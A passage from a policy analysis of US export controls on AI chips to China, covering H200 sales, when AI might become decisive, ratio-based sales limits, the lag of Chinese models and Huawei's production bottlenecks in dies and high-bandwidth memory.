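| 4 | 8 | 15 | 4 | 16 | 23 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 8 | 24 | 39 |

With the delay, the buyer has more than three times its normal computing power in year two and is still one unit ahead in year four. It is seven units behind in year five, and by year six it has 40 units instead of 63.

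A one-year delay costs the buyer whatever its home industry would have made in the latest year, minus what it made in the first. If output multiplies by g every year, the 8 imported units still outweigh the delay after n years as long as

g^(n − 1) − 1 < 8

With g = 2, the imports stop helping after 4.2 years. They help for 6.4 years with g = 1.5 and for only 3.4 with g = 2.5, so imports do the most lasting harm to a country whose chip industry was about to grow quickly. The length of the delay matters as much. If the imports set home output back by six months instead of a year, the paths with and without imports meet near the end of year five.

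If the imports cause no delay at all, the buyer keeps 8 more units than it would otherwise have had. That raises its total by 267 percent in year two, 53 percent in year four and 26 percent in year five. The gain shrinks further as chips age. If every chip works for exactly four years, the chips from year one are gone by the end of year five, and the gain falls to 4 units.

Whether American sales delay Chinese chipmakers is an empirical question on which the two camps disagree. Khan and colleagues hold that Huawei sells everything it can make, which puts China in the last column. Sacks thinks Nvidia's sales take revenue from Huawei, so he should expect a result closer to the second-to-last column. In that case, his policy would strengthen China for about four years before weakening it.

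The H200 sales were also much smaller than the imports in the table. CNAS estimated China's output for 2026 at 390,000 H200 equivalents. If that output counts as one unit, all 690,000 chips come to 1.8 units, and a full year's delay would cancel their benefit in the third year. But a purchase that small probably would not cause a full year's delay.

### Why the answer depends on timing

Which row of the table matters to an American official depends on when AI becomes decisive. Selling chips was a mistake if AI gives some country a decisive advantage in year two, but it may have slowed the rival down if nothing decisive happens before year six.

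*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (Brookings, 2026) uses this reasoning to defend the looser rules on H200s. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. If it were a few years off and needed chips that only America could supply, a blockade of a few years would let American firms get there first and keep a permanent lead. If it is not close, the same blockade shuts American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leaves the customers to Huawei, and the delay it causes ends too early to affect who builds superintelligence first.

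Brookings takes the question from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who reach the opposite conclusion. Sullivan had already called the H200 decision "nuts" when they asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI progress would speed up towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They argued that a lead in superintelligence would be hard to copy quickly. Since China is racing at full speed, they wanted controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, "to the limits of enforceability".

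In February 2026 Brookings argued that the plateau had arrived, because larger models were bringing only modest gains, the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and the Chinese company Zhipu had trained a model with comparable coding skills entirely on Chinese chips. The first point now looks wrong. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of model capabilities, above what the trend predicted. Even so, the case for tight controls on chips is weaker if decisive AI is far off.

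The plateau and the fading are hard to combine, because chips dilute quickly when companies are investing heavily in AI, and companies would invest less if AI stalled. If output grows 1.5-fold a year, a shipment equal to 10 percent of this year's output still equals 2 percent of annual output four years later, nearly eight times the share it would have with 2.5-fold growth. The H200s would therefore keep their value if progress were slow, though there would be less to win with them, while fast progress would erode their value but may bring a decisive moment before it is gone.

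In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas gives a reason to worry about the short window in particular. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work a person can.) He argues that China needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, not as much total computing power as America. When leading American training runs used about 100,000 chips, Chinese planners could hope to reach that number with a mix of imported, smuggled and domestic chips. By 2030 a single leading model may need millions, more than that mix could supply. A purchase of 10,000 H200s is a tenth of the smaller requirement and less than 1 percent of the larger.

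How likely does a decisive moment have to be, within two years, before a seller should refuse? Take the columns with and without imports, with the one-year delay. If only the difference in units counts, the buyer gains 7 in year two and loses 7 in year five, so the seller should refuse when it thinks that the early date is more likely than the late one. If proportions count, which seems closer to the truth for a race, the buyer has 3.3 times as much in year two and about a fifth less in year five. The break-even probability p then solves

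p × ln(10/3) = (1 − p) × ln(31/24)

which gives about 18 percent. A seller can think that decisive AI is probably far away and still have good reason not to sell. The threshold falls further if the late date brings nothing decisive at all, because then there is little to gain from being ahead in year five.

### How soon is soon?

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable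 Tasks* (2026). If the horizon kept doubling every four months, models would complete a month of work (about 170 hours) by the autumn of 2027 and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) by the autumn of 2028. An H200 bought in 2026 would still be in service on both dates.

The same update gives reasons to doubt such an extrapolation, which rests on tasks whose answers a computer or a grader can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

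In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own trials, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. They also discuss drug development, where a faster search for drugs would still be followed by clinical trials that take years.

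If they are right, the contest depends on how well a country's firms, hospitals and ministries use AI over a decade, not on any single year. Chips from 2024, even 10,000 of them, will no longer matter halfway through that decade. Slow adoption also has a drawback for the sellers, because it gives Huawei time to catch up before most Chinese users have settled on a supplier.

The strongest evidence for a short window comes from inside one laboratory. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI speeds up the making of better AI.) METR attributed about 80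 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the speed-up AI caused. Anthropic's chief executive is also a leading opponent of the chip sales.

METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation for the doubling of speed, which it traced to added AI labour. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI progress could become explosive, argues that this shows a shortage of computing power has not yet held research back. A shortage could still do so later, when many more AI researchers are competing for chips to test their ideas. Davidson now thinks fully automated AI research is much more likely to arrive soon, but that progress is only moderately more likely to keep accelerating afterwards.

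OpenAI's numbers from the same month are less dramatic. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code to serve models, and people remained central throughout. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that real research is much messier than METR's tests, and that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening.

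These findings are compatible. AI is speeding up research in the leading laboratories considerably, but no published evidence shows that it can do the research on its own. Decisive AI by 2028 is therefore possible, though the evidence doesn't make it likely. With a threshold of 18 percent, a probability well below 50 percent is enough to count against large sales.

OpenAI's report also allows a rough estimate of what a buyer could do with chips in a short window. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. An H200 rented for about $4 an hour at the end of 2025, so $2,400 would rent 25 of them for a day. At that rate, 10,000 H200s could support about 400 such researchers, and probably more, because list prices include a profit. The buyer would still need a model good enough to be worth running.

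### A limit that moves

Policymakers who don't know when AI will become decisive can make the limit adjust as technology changes. The January 2026 rule instead sets a fixed ceiling on chip performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that it cut the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one a Chinese firm could get from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. With Nvidia's chips doubling in speed every 1.43 years, the old gap would return in about four years unless officials raised the ceiling.

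The White House has also described its aim as keeping China about 18 months behind. A limit tied to that aim would rise as Nvidia's chips improved. At the same doubling rate, Chinese buyers would always get chips about half as fast as the best American ones, even if Huawei made no progress.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would tie the limit to the best chips that Chinese factories make in commercial quantities, much as the House Select Committee had proposed. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for customers, while Chinese developers would not automatically benefit from every American advance. The H200 would exceed this limit because it beats Huawei's 910C on speed and memory.

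They would limit chip sales by setting a floor on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. That ratio was somewhere between 9 and 12 to 1 in April 2026, and they suggest a floor of 8 or 9 to 1. Suppose America has 100 units of computing power and China has 10. A floor of 9 to 1 would let China have 11.1, so sellers could ship 1.1. If a year later America has 250 units and China has 15 from its own factories, the same floor would let China have 27.8, so sellers could ship 12.8.

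The effect of a single shipment fades, but in the example the ratio renews the allowance every year at the pace of American growth, so the buyer's relative position never slips. The absolute gap still widens, from 90 units to 222. The rule also insures Beijing against shortfalls at Huawei, because Nvidia may supply whatever Huawei fails to make. By the reasoning of Bai and colleagues, a dependable promise of future access should discourage Chinese investment more than the stop-start sales of 2025 and 2026 did. It would also keep Chinese AI developers better supplied.

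Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee that proposed the 10 percent cap, wants sales to stop whenever America's advantage falls below 10 to 1 and resume when it rises above that. Estimates of the current ratio fall on both sides of 10, so it is unclear whether his rule would permit sales today.

The main practical difficulty is counting the chips China makes. American officials put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. Suppose the ratio allows China to add 1 million chips in a year when America adds 10 million. If Washington believes the lower figure, it licenses 800,000 Nvidia chips. If the higher figure is true, China adds 1.6 million and the year's ratio is about 6 to 1. The extra chips would keep running for years after Washington corrected its estimate. Phillips-Robins and Tan object to a yearly count because a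 whole year of orders would depend on one number that could be wrong.

A national ratio also does not capture the danger that Harithas describes. American computing power is spread across several rival laboratories and many cloud customers. If Beijing pooled computing power equal to a ninth of the American total for one developer, that developer might have as much as any single American company. A limit designed for a short race would also have to cap the size of the largest cluster.

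Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that any ratio will rest on bad data and say officials should choose which mistake they would rather make. That choice depends on when they expect AI to become decisive. Someone who fears decisive AI by 2028 should assume the higher figure for Huawei's output and license fewer chips. Someone who expects a slow decade can use the lower figure, since an excess shipment in 2026 will be a small part of China's computing power long before 2036.

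## Does extra computing power become a lasting lead in AI models?

By the shares Cass cites, America's AI computing power went from about one and a half times China's in October 2022 to more than five times. Over roughly the same period, the best Chinese models stayed about half a year behind the best American ones and caught up on some tests. This fits badly with the assumption behind every limit on chip sales, that a country with less computing power will end up with worse AI models.

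### Measuring the two gaps

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips the United States or China has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put America's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, but it sorted machines by location, and a firm in one country can rent a machine in another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026) sorts chips by owner but leaves out those smuggled into China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. At that estimate, a 9 to 1 American lead in legal chips would shrink to about 6 to 1 once smuggled chips were counted.

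Single sites are easier to watch. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing power of 81,000 H100s by August 2026. The researchers used satellite photographs to see when each building was finished and whether its cooling fans were turning, and they estimated the computing power from the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the kinds of chip Huawei had available. They put the site at about 7 percent of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

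The same comparison can be made in years. Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centres has an American site at 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger got there two years later. A further building should bring it to 141,000 in February 2028, three years after an American site passed that level. On this measure China is falling further behind. (An H100 equivalent, as ChinaTalk explains, compares chips only by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which flatters chips with slow memory or poor connections.)

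Models are harder to compare. The usual method is to test a Chinese model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, then find the earlier American model that did about as well and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI used this method and found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in those years was American.

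The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, to be about as good as a model OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the lag for GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was six months. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same two models only on hacking tasks. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

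CAISI's method treats models like pupils sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

probability of solving the task = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fits both numbers to the results and reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. A few months' lag can therefore be a big difference in useful work.

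Other measures show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, calls the performance gap "effectively closed" in its *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). It had shrunk to 2.7 percent by March 2026, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 percent on LiveBench, another set of tests, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported. Yet by late November the leading American model scored 65 on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the leading Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which adds that the firm had just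 changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models.

Much of the disagreement comes from easy tests, which can't show which model is ahead when every model scores close to 100 percent. On one set of school mathematics problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 99.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80.

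Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind instead of eight. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many laboratories, including American ones, buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they trail. CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some of them private, so its estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag deserves more weight than the 3 percent. But CAISI is an agency of one of the competitors, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis showed a steady one in the spring.

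The gap between two models can also shrink in months without shrinking in points. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities used to rise by 6 points a year, and has risen by 14 a year since developers began training models to reason at length in late 2024. A seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points at the old pace and equals 8 at the new one. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones but still 8 points behind. That comparison is between open and closed models, but the leading open models are mostly Chinese, so China may have cut its lag nearly in half without getting any closer in ability.

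### How few chips a good model needs

The final training run for a strong model uses a small share of a country's chips. Epoch AI has estimated how many calculations some of these runs took. The table uses those estimates to show how long each run would take the firm with 10,000 H200s, if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed.

| Model | Released | Training calculations (trillion trillion) | Epoch AI score | Time on 10,000 H200s |
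|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 | 15 days |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, China) | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 | 53 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 | 8 months |
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 | 4.8 years |

Four months later, Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, came within 2.4 points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the calculations. Epoch AI calls its figures for the other three models speculative, but even if Grok 4 used only a third of the estimate, Moonshot would have used about a fortieth as much. If China had the equivalent of 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies, 10,000 H200s were half a percent of the national stock. Experiments and failed runs use much more computing power than the final run, but Moonshot's final run was small.

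A follower can get by with less computation because others have already found out what works. Ordinary language models compare each new word with every earlier word in the text, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. DeepSeek published a method that compares each new word with only a selection of the earlier ones, and Z.ai then built the method into its own model, as Hugging Face's *GLM-5* describes. Software spreads the same way. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites vLLM, a free program that lets the same chips serve two to four times as many requests. American firms also borrow from Chinese ones, as the coding company Cursor did when it built its own model on top of a Chinese model.

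Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a more direct kind of copying. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and blamed Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has said that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the design. The best evidence that distillation mattered is that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release after the American companies got better at blocking distillation. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the blocking was part of the reason for the delay.

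Copying can explain why the lag has been so steady. A developer can't distil a model until someone releases it, so copying keeps a follower close to the leader but doesn't put it ahead. A few thousand extra chips might therefore change the lag very little while copying remains easy.

### One good model and a whole industry

Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy, predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, and that this would matter less than people feared. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares chips to production lines. A company with one line can still make a flagship product as good as its competitor's, but it can't make many, each one costs more, and it has no spare line for trying something new.

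A country with few chips can likewise put enough of them into one project to train a strong model. It then struggles to serve large numbers of users, to test many ideas at once and to support several leading laboratories. Heim thinks that running models will matter most. If AI systems do the work of employees, a country with ten times the computing power can employ ten times as many, and he expects that economic advantage to compound. (The shares in his own chart, 77 percent for America and 12 for China, give a ratio of about 6.)

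The scale of the difference supports him. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* estimates that OpenAI alone had data centres equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, not far short of the 2 million implied for the whole of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's total at about 5 million.

Kimi K3 is a good example of what Heim described. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Moonshot released it in July 2026, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of designing web pages and other user interfaces. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By September it was ninth, behind newer models from four American companies, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It was also weaker at hacking than its overall rank suggested.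 In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the strongest American models fully took over the target program in 20 of 41 hacking tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The number of Chinese developers is harder to reconcile with Heim's argument. He expected scarce chips to limit how many companies could compete at the frontier, but Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three top American developers against dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. This is partly because public methods and downloadable models let many firms release good models, though few of them reach the top. Bloomberg Intelligence counted only 3 Chinese models among the 15 on LiveBench. It also found more than 1,100 language models competing in China's price war, and thinks the industry might not make money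 until 2030.

Leaderboards therefore miss most of what a chip purchase does. With 10,000 more H200s, a firm could train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking every two weeks, or serve perhaps 80 million people a month on IAPS's figures. A leaderboard would show only the best model that resulted, so the steady lag is weak evidence that sales are harmless. Serving capacity wears out with the chips, though, and only the revenue loop could make it last.

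### How Chinese laboratories coped

eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the shortage had led Chinese technology leaders to lower expectations in public. Their engineers had been working around the shortage for years.

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, one of the weakened chips Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek's models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each calculation uses only some of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alibaba's Qwen3 has the same design and uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs like models three or four times its size.

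Chinese companies save chips when serving users by processing many people's requests together in large batches, and some use one group of chips to read questions and another to write answers, as SemiAnalysis describes. Large batches make each user wait longer, which may explain why one Chinese start-up founder quoted in eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* found DeepSeek's model "too slow" and chose a competitor. Visits to DeepSeek's chatbot site fell by almost 40 percent between February and July 2025, though the company was also late with a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

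Of the ways to adapt to a chip shortage, developing more efficient methods is the most likely to have a lasting effect, since those methods still work after the shortage ends. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too and keep its tenfold advantage in computing power.

Other firms rented computing power. Moonshot trains its models this way and prefers foreign suppliers, so it is exposed to the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses access to foreign suppliers completely, and that computing power available in China could not fill the gap. Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and looked for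 capacity in Europe.

### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Jin and colleagues argue that American restrictions led Chinese firms to look for other chips and also made open models, which anyone can download, change and run, more valuable to China because it couldn't count on foreign technology. The controls may therefore have encouraged the open exchange of models and methods that keeps the model gap small.

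To test this, they counted forks on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, around four American policy decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to work on it. For the five weeks around each decision, they compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and activity in China with activity in the United States.

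After the decisions, forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around the decisions that directly limited access to chips.

The weakest part of the design is that Jin and colleagues used the time of day to decide who was Chinese. They assigned forks made through hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States, so the Chinese group covers 18 of the 24 hours. If the study uses Universal Time, as GitHub's public records do, the Chinese group includes the whole working day in Europe and the morning in New York. A group that starts with more forks will also show a larger rise in the number of forks when both groups grow by the same percentage.

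Another problem is that DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, within five weeks of that month's new controls. Programmers would have copied code related to a popular new model even without the controls. The first decision, the CHIPS Act, was mainly a subsidy for American factories.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers wrote more about saving computing power after 2022, for example about shrinking models or running them on phones. But they compared the number of papers on each topic, not each topic's share of all AI papers. China's output of AI papers was growing quickly overall, so the count could have risen for any topic. They describe the pattern as "associated with" the controls, which is as much as the data support.

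They also compared 189 official releases from American and Chinese developers with 1,792 versions that other people had adapted from such models. The best adapted versions often matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. The benchmarks were public, however, so some people may have trained their versions to do well on them. The results suggest that other people can keep improving an open model on their own chips after its maker has moved on. Anyone can use the improved versions, in America as well as China, so openness narrows the gap between the leaders and everyone else without giving China a lead.

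### What a lasting lead would look like

If extra computing power produced a lasting lead in models, the follower's lag would grow after a gap in computing power opened, and it would not shrink back once the follower could get chips again.

If Moonshot released a new model every twelve months instead of every six, as in its forecast, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The company would then be about three months further behind on average, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If access returned and Moonshot went back to releasing every six months, those three months would disappear. The damage would last only if each new model was also further behind the frontier at release, perhaps because the company had run fewer experiments or lost its best engineers.

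No episode so far allows a test of whether extra computing power becomes a lasting lead. After the 2022 export controls, a large gap in computing power opened but Chinese models did not fall lastingly further behind. However, Chinese firms never really lost access to American chips. They bought H800s and H20s, rented chips abroad and used smuggled ones. Many were also just starting to build chatbots in 2023, so some catching up was likely anyway. The halt in H20 sales in 2025 lasted three months, and laboratories kept the chips they already had.

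The H200 sales of 2026 are also a poor test of whether extra computing power produces a lasting lead. The roughly 90,000 chips in Nvidia's October quarter would have added less than 5 percent to China's stock. DeepSeek released the model that narrowed the gap on LiveBench about a month after the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent, too soon for those chips to have contributed much.

The November rule on foreign data centres offers a better test, because it affects some companies more than others. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If the rule matters, the more exposed companies should fall behind the others after the grace period for existing data centres ends on 17 February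 2027.

American companies are also blocking distillation, which would slow Chinese laboratories too. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests a way to distinguish this effect from that of losing rented chips. He expects the loss of distillation to hurt the smaller updates between major releases, which depend more on refining an existing model. Losing chips should hurt the flagship models, because training a new model from scratch takes far more computing power. A delay to Moonshot's Kimi K4, which one person close to the company now expects around the middle of 2027, would be a sign that losing chips had slowed the company, especially if its smaller updates kept arriving on time.

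Z.ai is a poor control group because it may also delay GLM-5.5 in response to the rule, and a three-month delay is hard to detect in a lag that has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Testing whether the damage lasts would also require the US government to restore access, but the bills before Congress in December would tighten the limits further.

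## Have chip sales held back China's own chip industry?

David Sacks defended the H200 sales as a way to take revenue from Huawei, while Khan and colleagues argued that Huawei sells everything it can make. Prices and shipments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support Khan and colleagues on the number of chips Huawei makes. These data are less useful for estimating how much money Huawei loses, and the answer is different for China's makers of chipmaking machines.

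### What holds Chinese output down

Huawei assembles an AI chip from dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Its output depends on whichever ingredient is scarcest, and orders count as an ingredient:

chips made = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and orders

An Ascend 910C uses two dies and eight memory stacks. With 3 million good dies, 8 million stacks and orders for 1.3 million chips, Huawei has enough dies for 1.5 million chips but enough memory for only 1 million, so it makes 1 million. Nvidia could win 300,000 of those orders without reducing Huawei's output, but each further order it won would reduce that output by one chip.

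Most of the dies now have to come from SMIC, the only Chinese company that mass-produces processors with 7-nanometre technology, roughly what Nvidia used in 2020. Export controls bar SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography scanners, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density TSMC achieves for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

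Defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. The share of dies that work shrinks exponentially with their area:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies from the same production line would. Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield. At the same defect density, the share that work would rise from 18 percent to 35. A wafer also fits about 140 of the smaller dies but only 80 of the larger, so at two dies per chip it supplies about 25 of the new chips instead of 7. The Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C, with about half the speed of an H100 on 8-bit numbers, but each wafer still produces roughly twice as much computing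 power. McGuire suggested that the drop in speed could mean Huawei was struggling to make good chips at scale. That is probably right, and smaller dies were a sensible way to cope.

High-bandwidth memory has been an even tighter limit. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks of it in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. SMIC could have supplied dies for more than 5 million. Beijing also seems to have seen memory as the bottleneck, because in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory but not those on lithography machines. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume in late November 2026. Huawei sells chips containing memory that carries its own brand names, but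 it has not said who makes that memory.

Huawei has partly got around the shortage of fast memory by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR uses slower memory, probably close to the kind found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. It is used for reading the user's question, a stage that depends more on calculation than on memory speed. The 950DT has faster memory and is used for writing the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's numbers from memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, half of them 950PRs.

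For half of Huawei's chips, output is limited by SMIC's wafer supply or by customer demand, not by high-bandwidth memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to wafer supply. SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC to have spare capacity by the end of 2025, but its forecast assumed that every Huawei chip would need high-bandwidth memory.

### Too few chips or too few customers?

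Huawei has been raising its prices, which suggests it is not short of customers. By September 2026 it was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,500) for a 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000. The 910C went from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, and the 950PR from 60,000 to more than 80,000. Chinese chipmakers were buying memory through unofficial channels at several times the price paid elsewhere. One smaller designer, Iluvatar CoreX, gave ByteDance chips it had set aside for its own use.

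Rising costs alone could explain higher prices, but not why the chips still sold. The 910C was sold out in August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on existing orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

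SMIC's results are weaker evidence on this question than they look, because most of its capacity makes simpler chips. The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that the company used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. The figure was 68.1 percent in early 2023. But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that growth came mainly from chips other than processors. The factories may be full because data centres need many power and networking parts.

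A few people thought demand was the problem. Xiang Ligang, a prominent Chinese technology commentator, said in December 2025 that China had no shortage of chips and that some of its computing centres were underused, according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*. But centres can stand idle during a shortage if they have the wrong chips or are in the wrong place, and the sales of 2026 make it hard to believe that there was no shortage.

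A semiconductor consultant quoted in the same article had a better argument. He said that Huawei's sales relied heavily on government buyers, and that no Chinese cloud company treated home-made chips as its main choice. He estimated that the cloud companies needed at least 4 million AI chips, which was enough demand for both Nvidia and its Chinese competitors in the short term. In the longer term, though, H200 sales could make the companies more reliant on Nvidia's software. On this view, American sales affected who bought Huawei's chips more than how many it sold.

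The cloud companies have since moved towards Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 60 Chinese technology executives in June 2026. Their companies were spending 30 percent of their AI chip budgets on local products and planned to spend 46 percent over the next year. With supply so tight, much of the extra money will probably go into higher prices at first.

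### What Huawei learns from its customers

Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, it can still lose demanding customers to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to the leading AI laboratories, which push its chips to their limits and expose faults that Nvidia then fixes. Huawei needs the same help from such customers to improve its own software, CANN.

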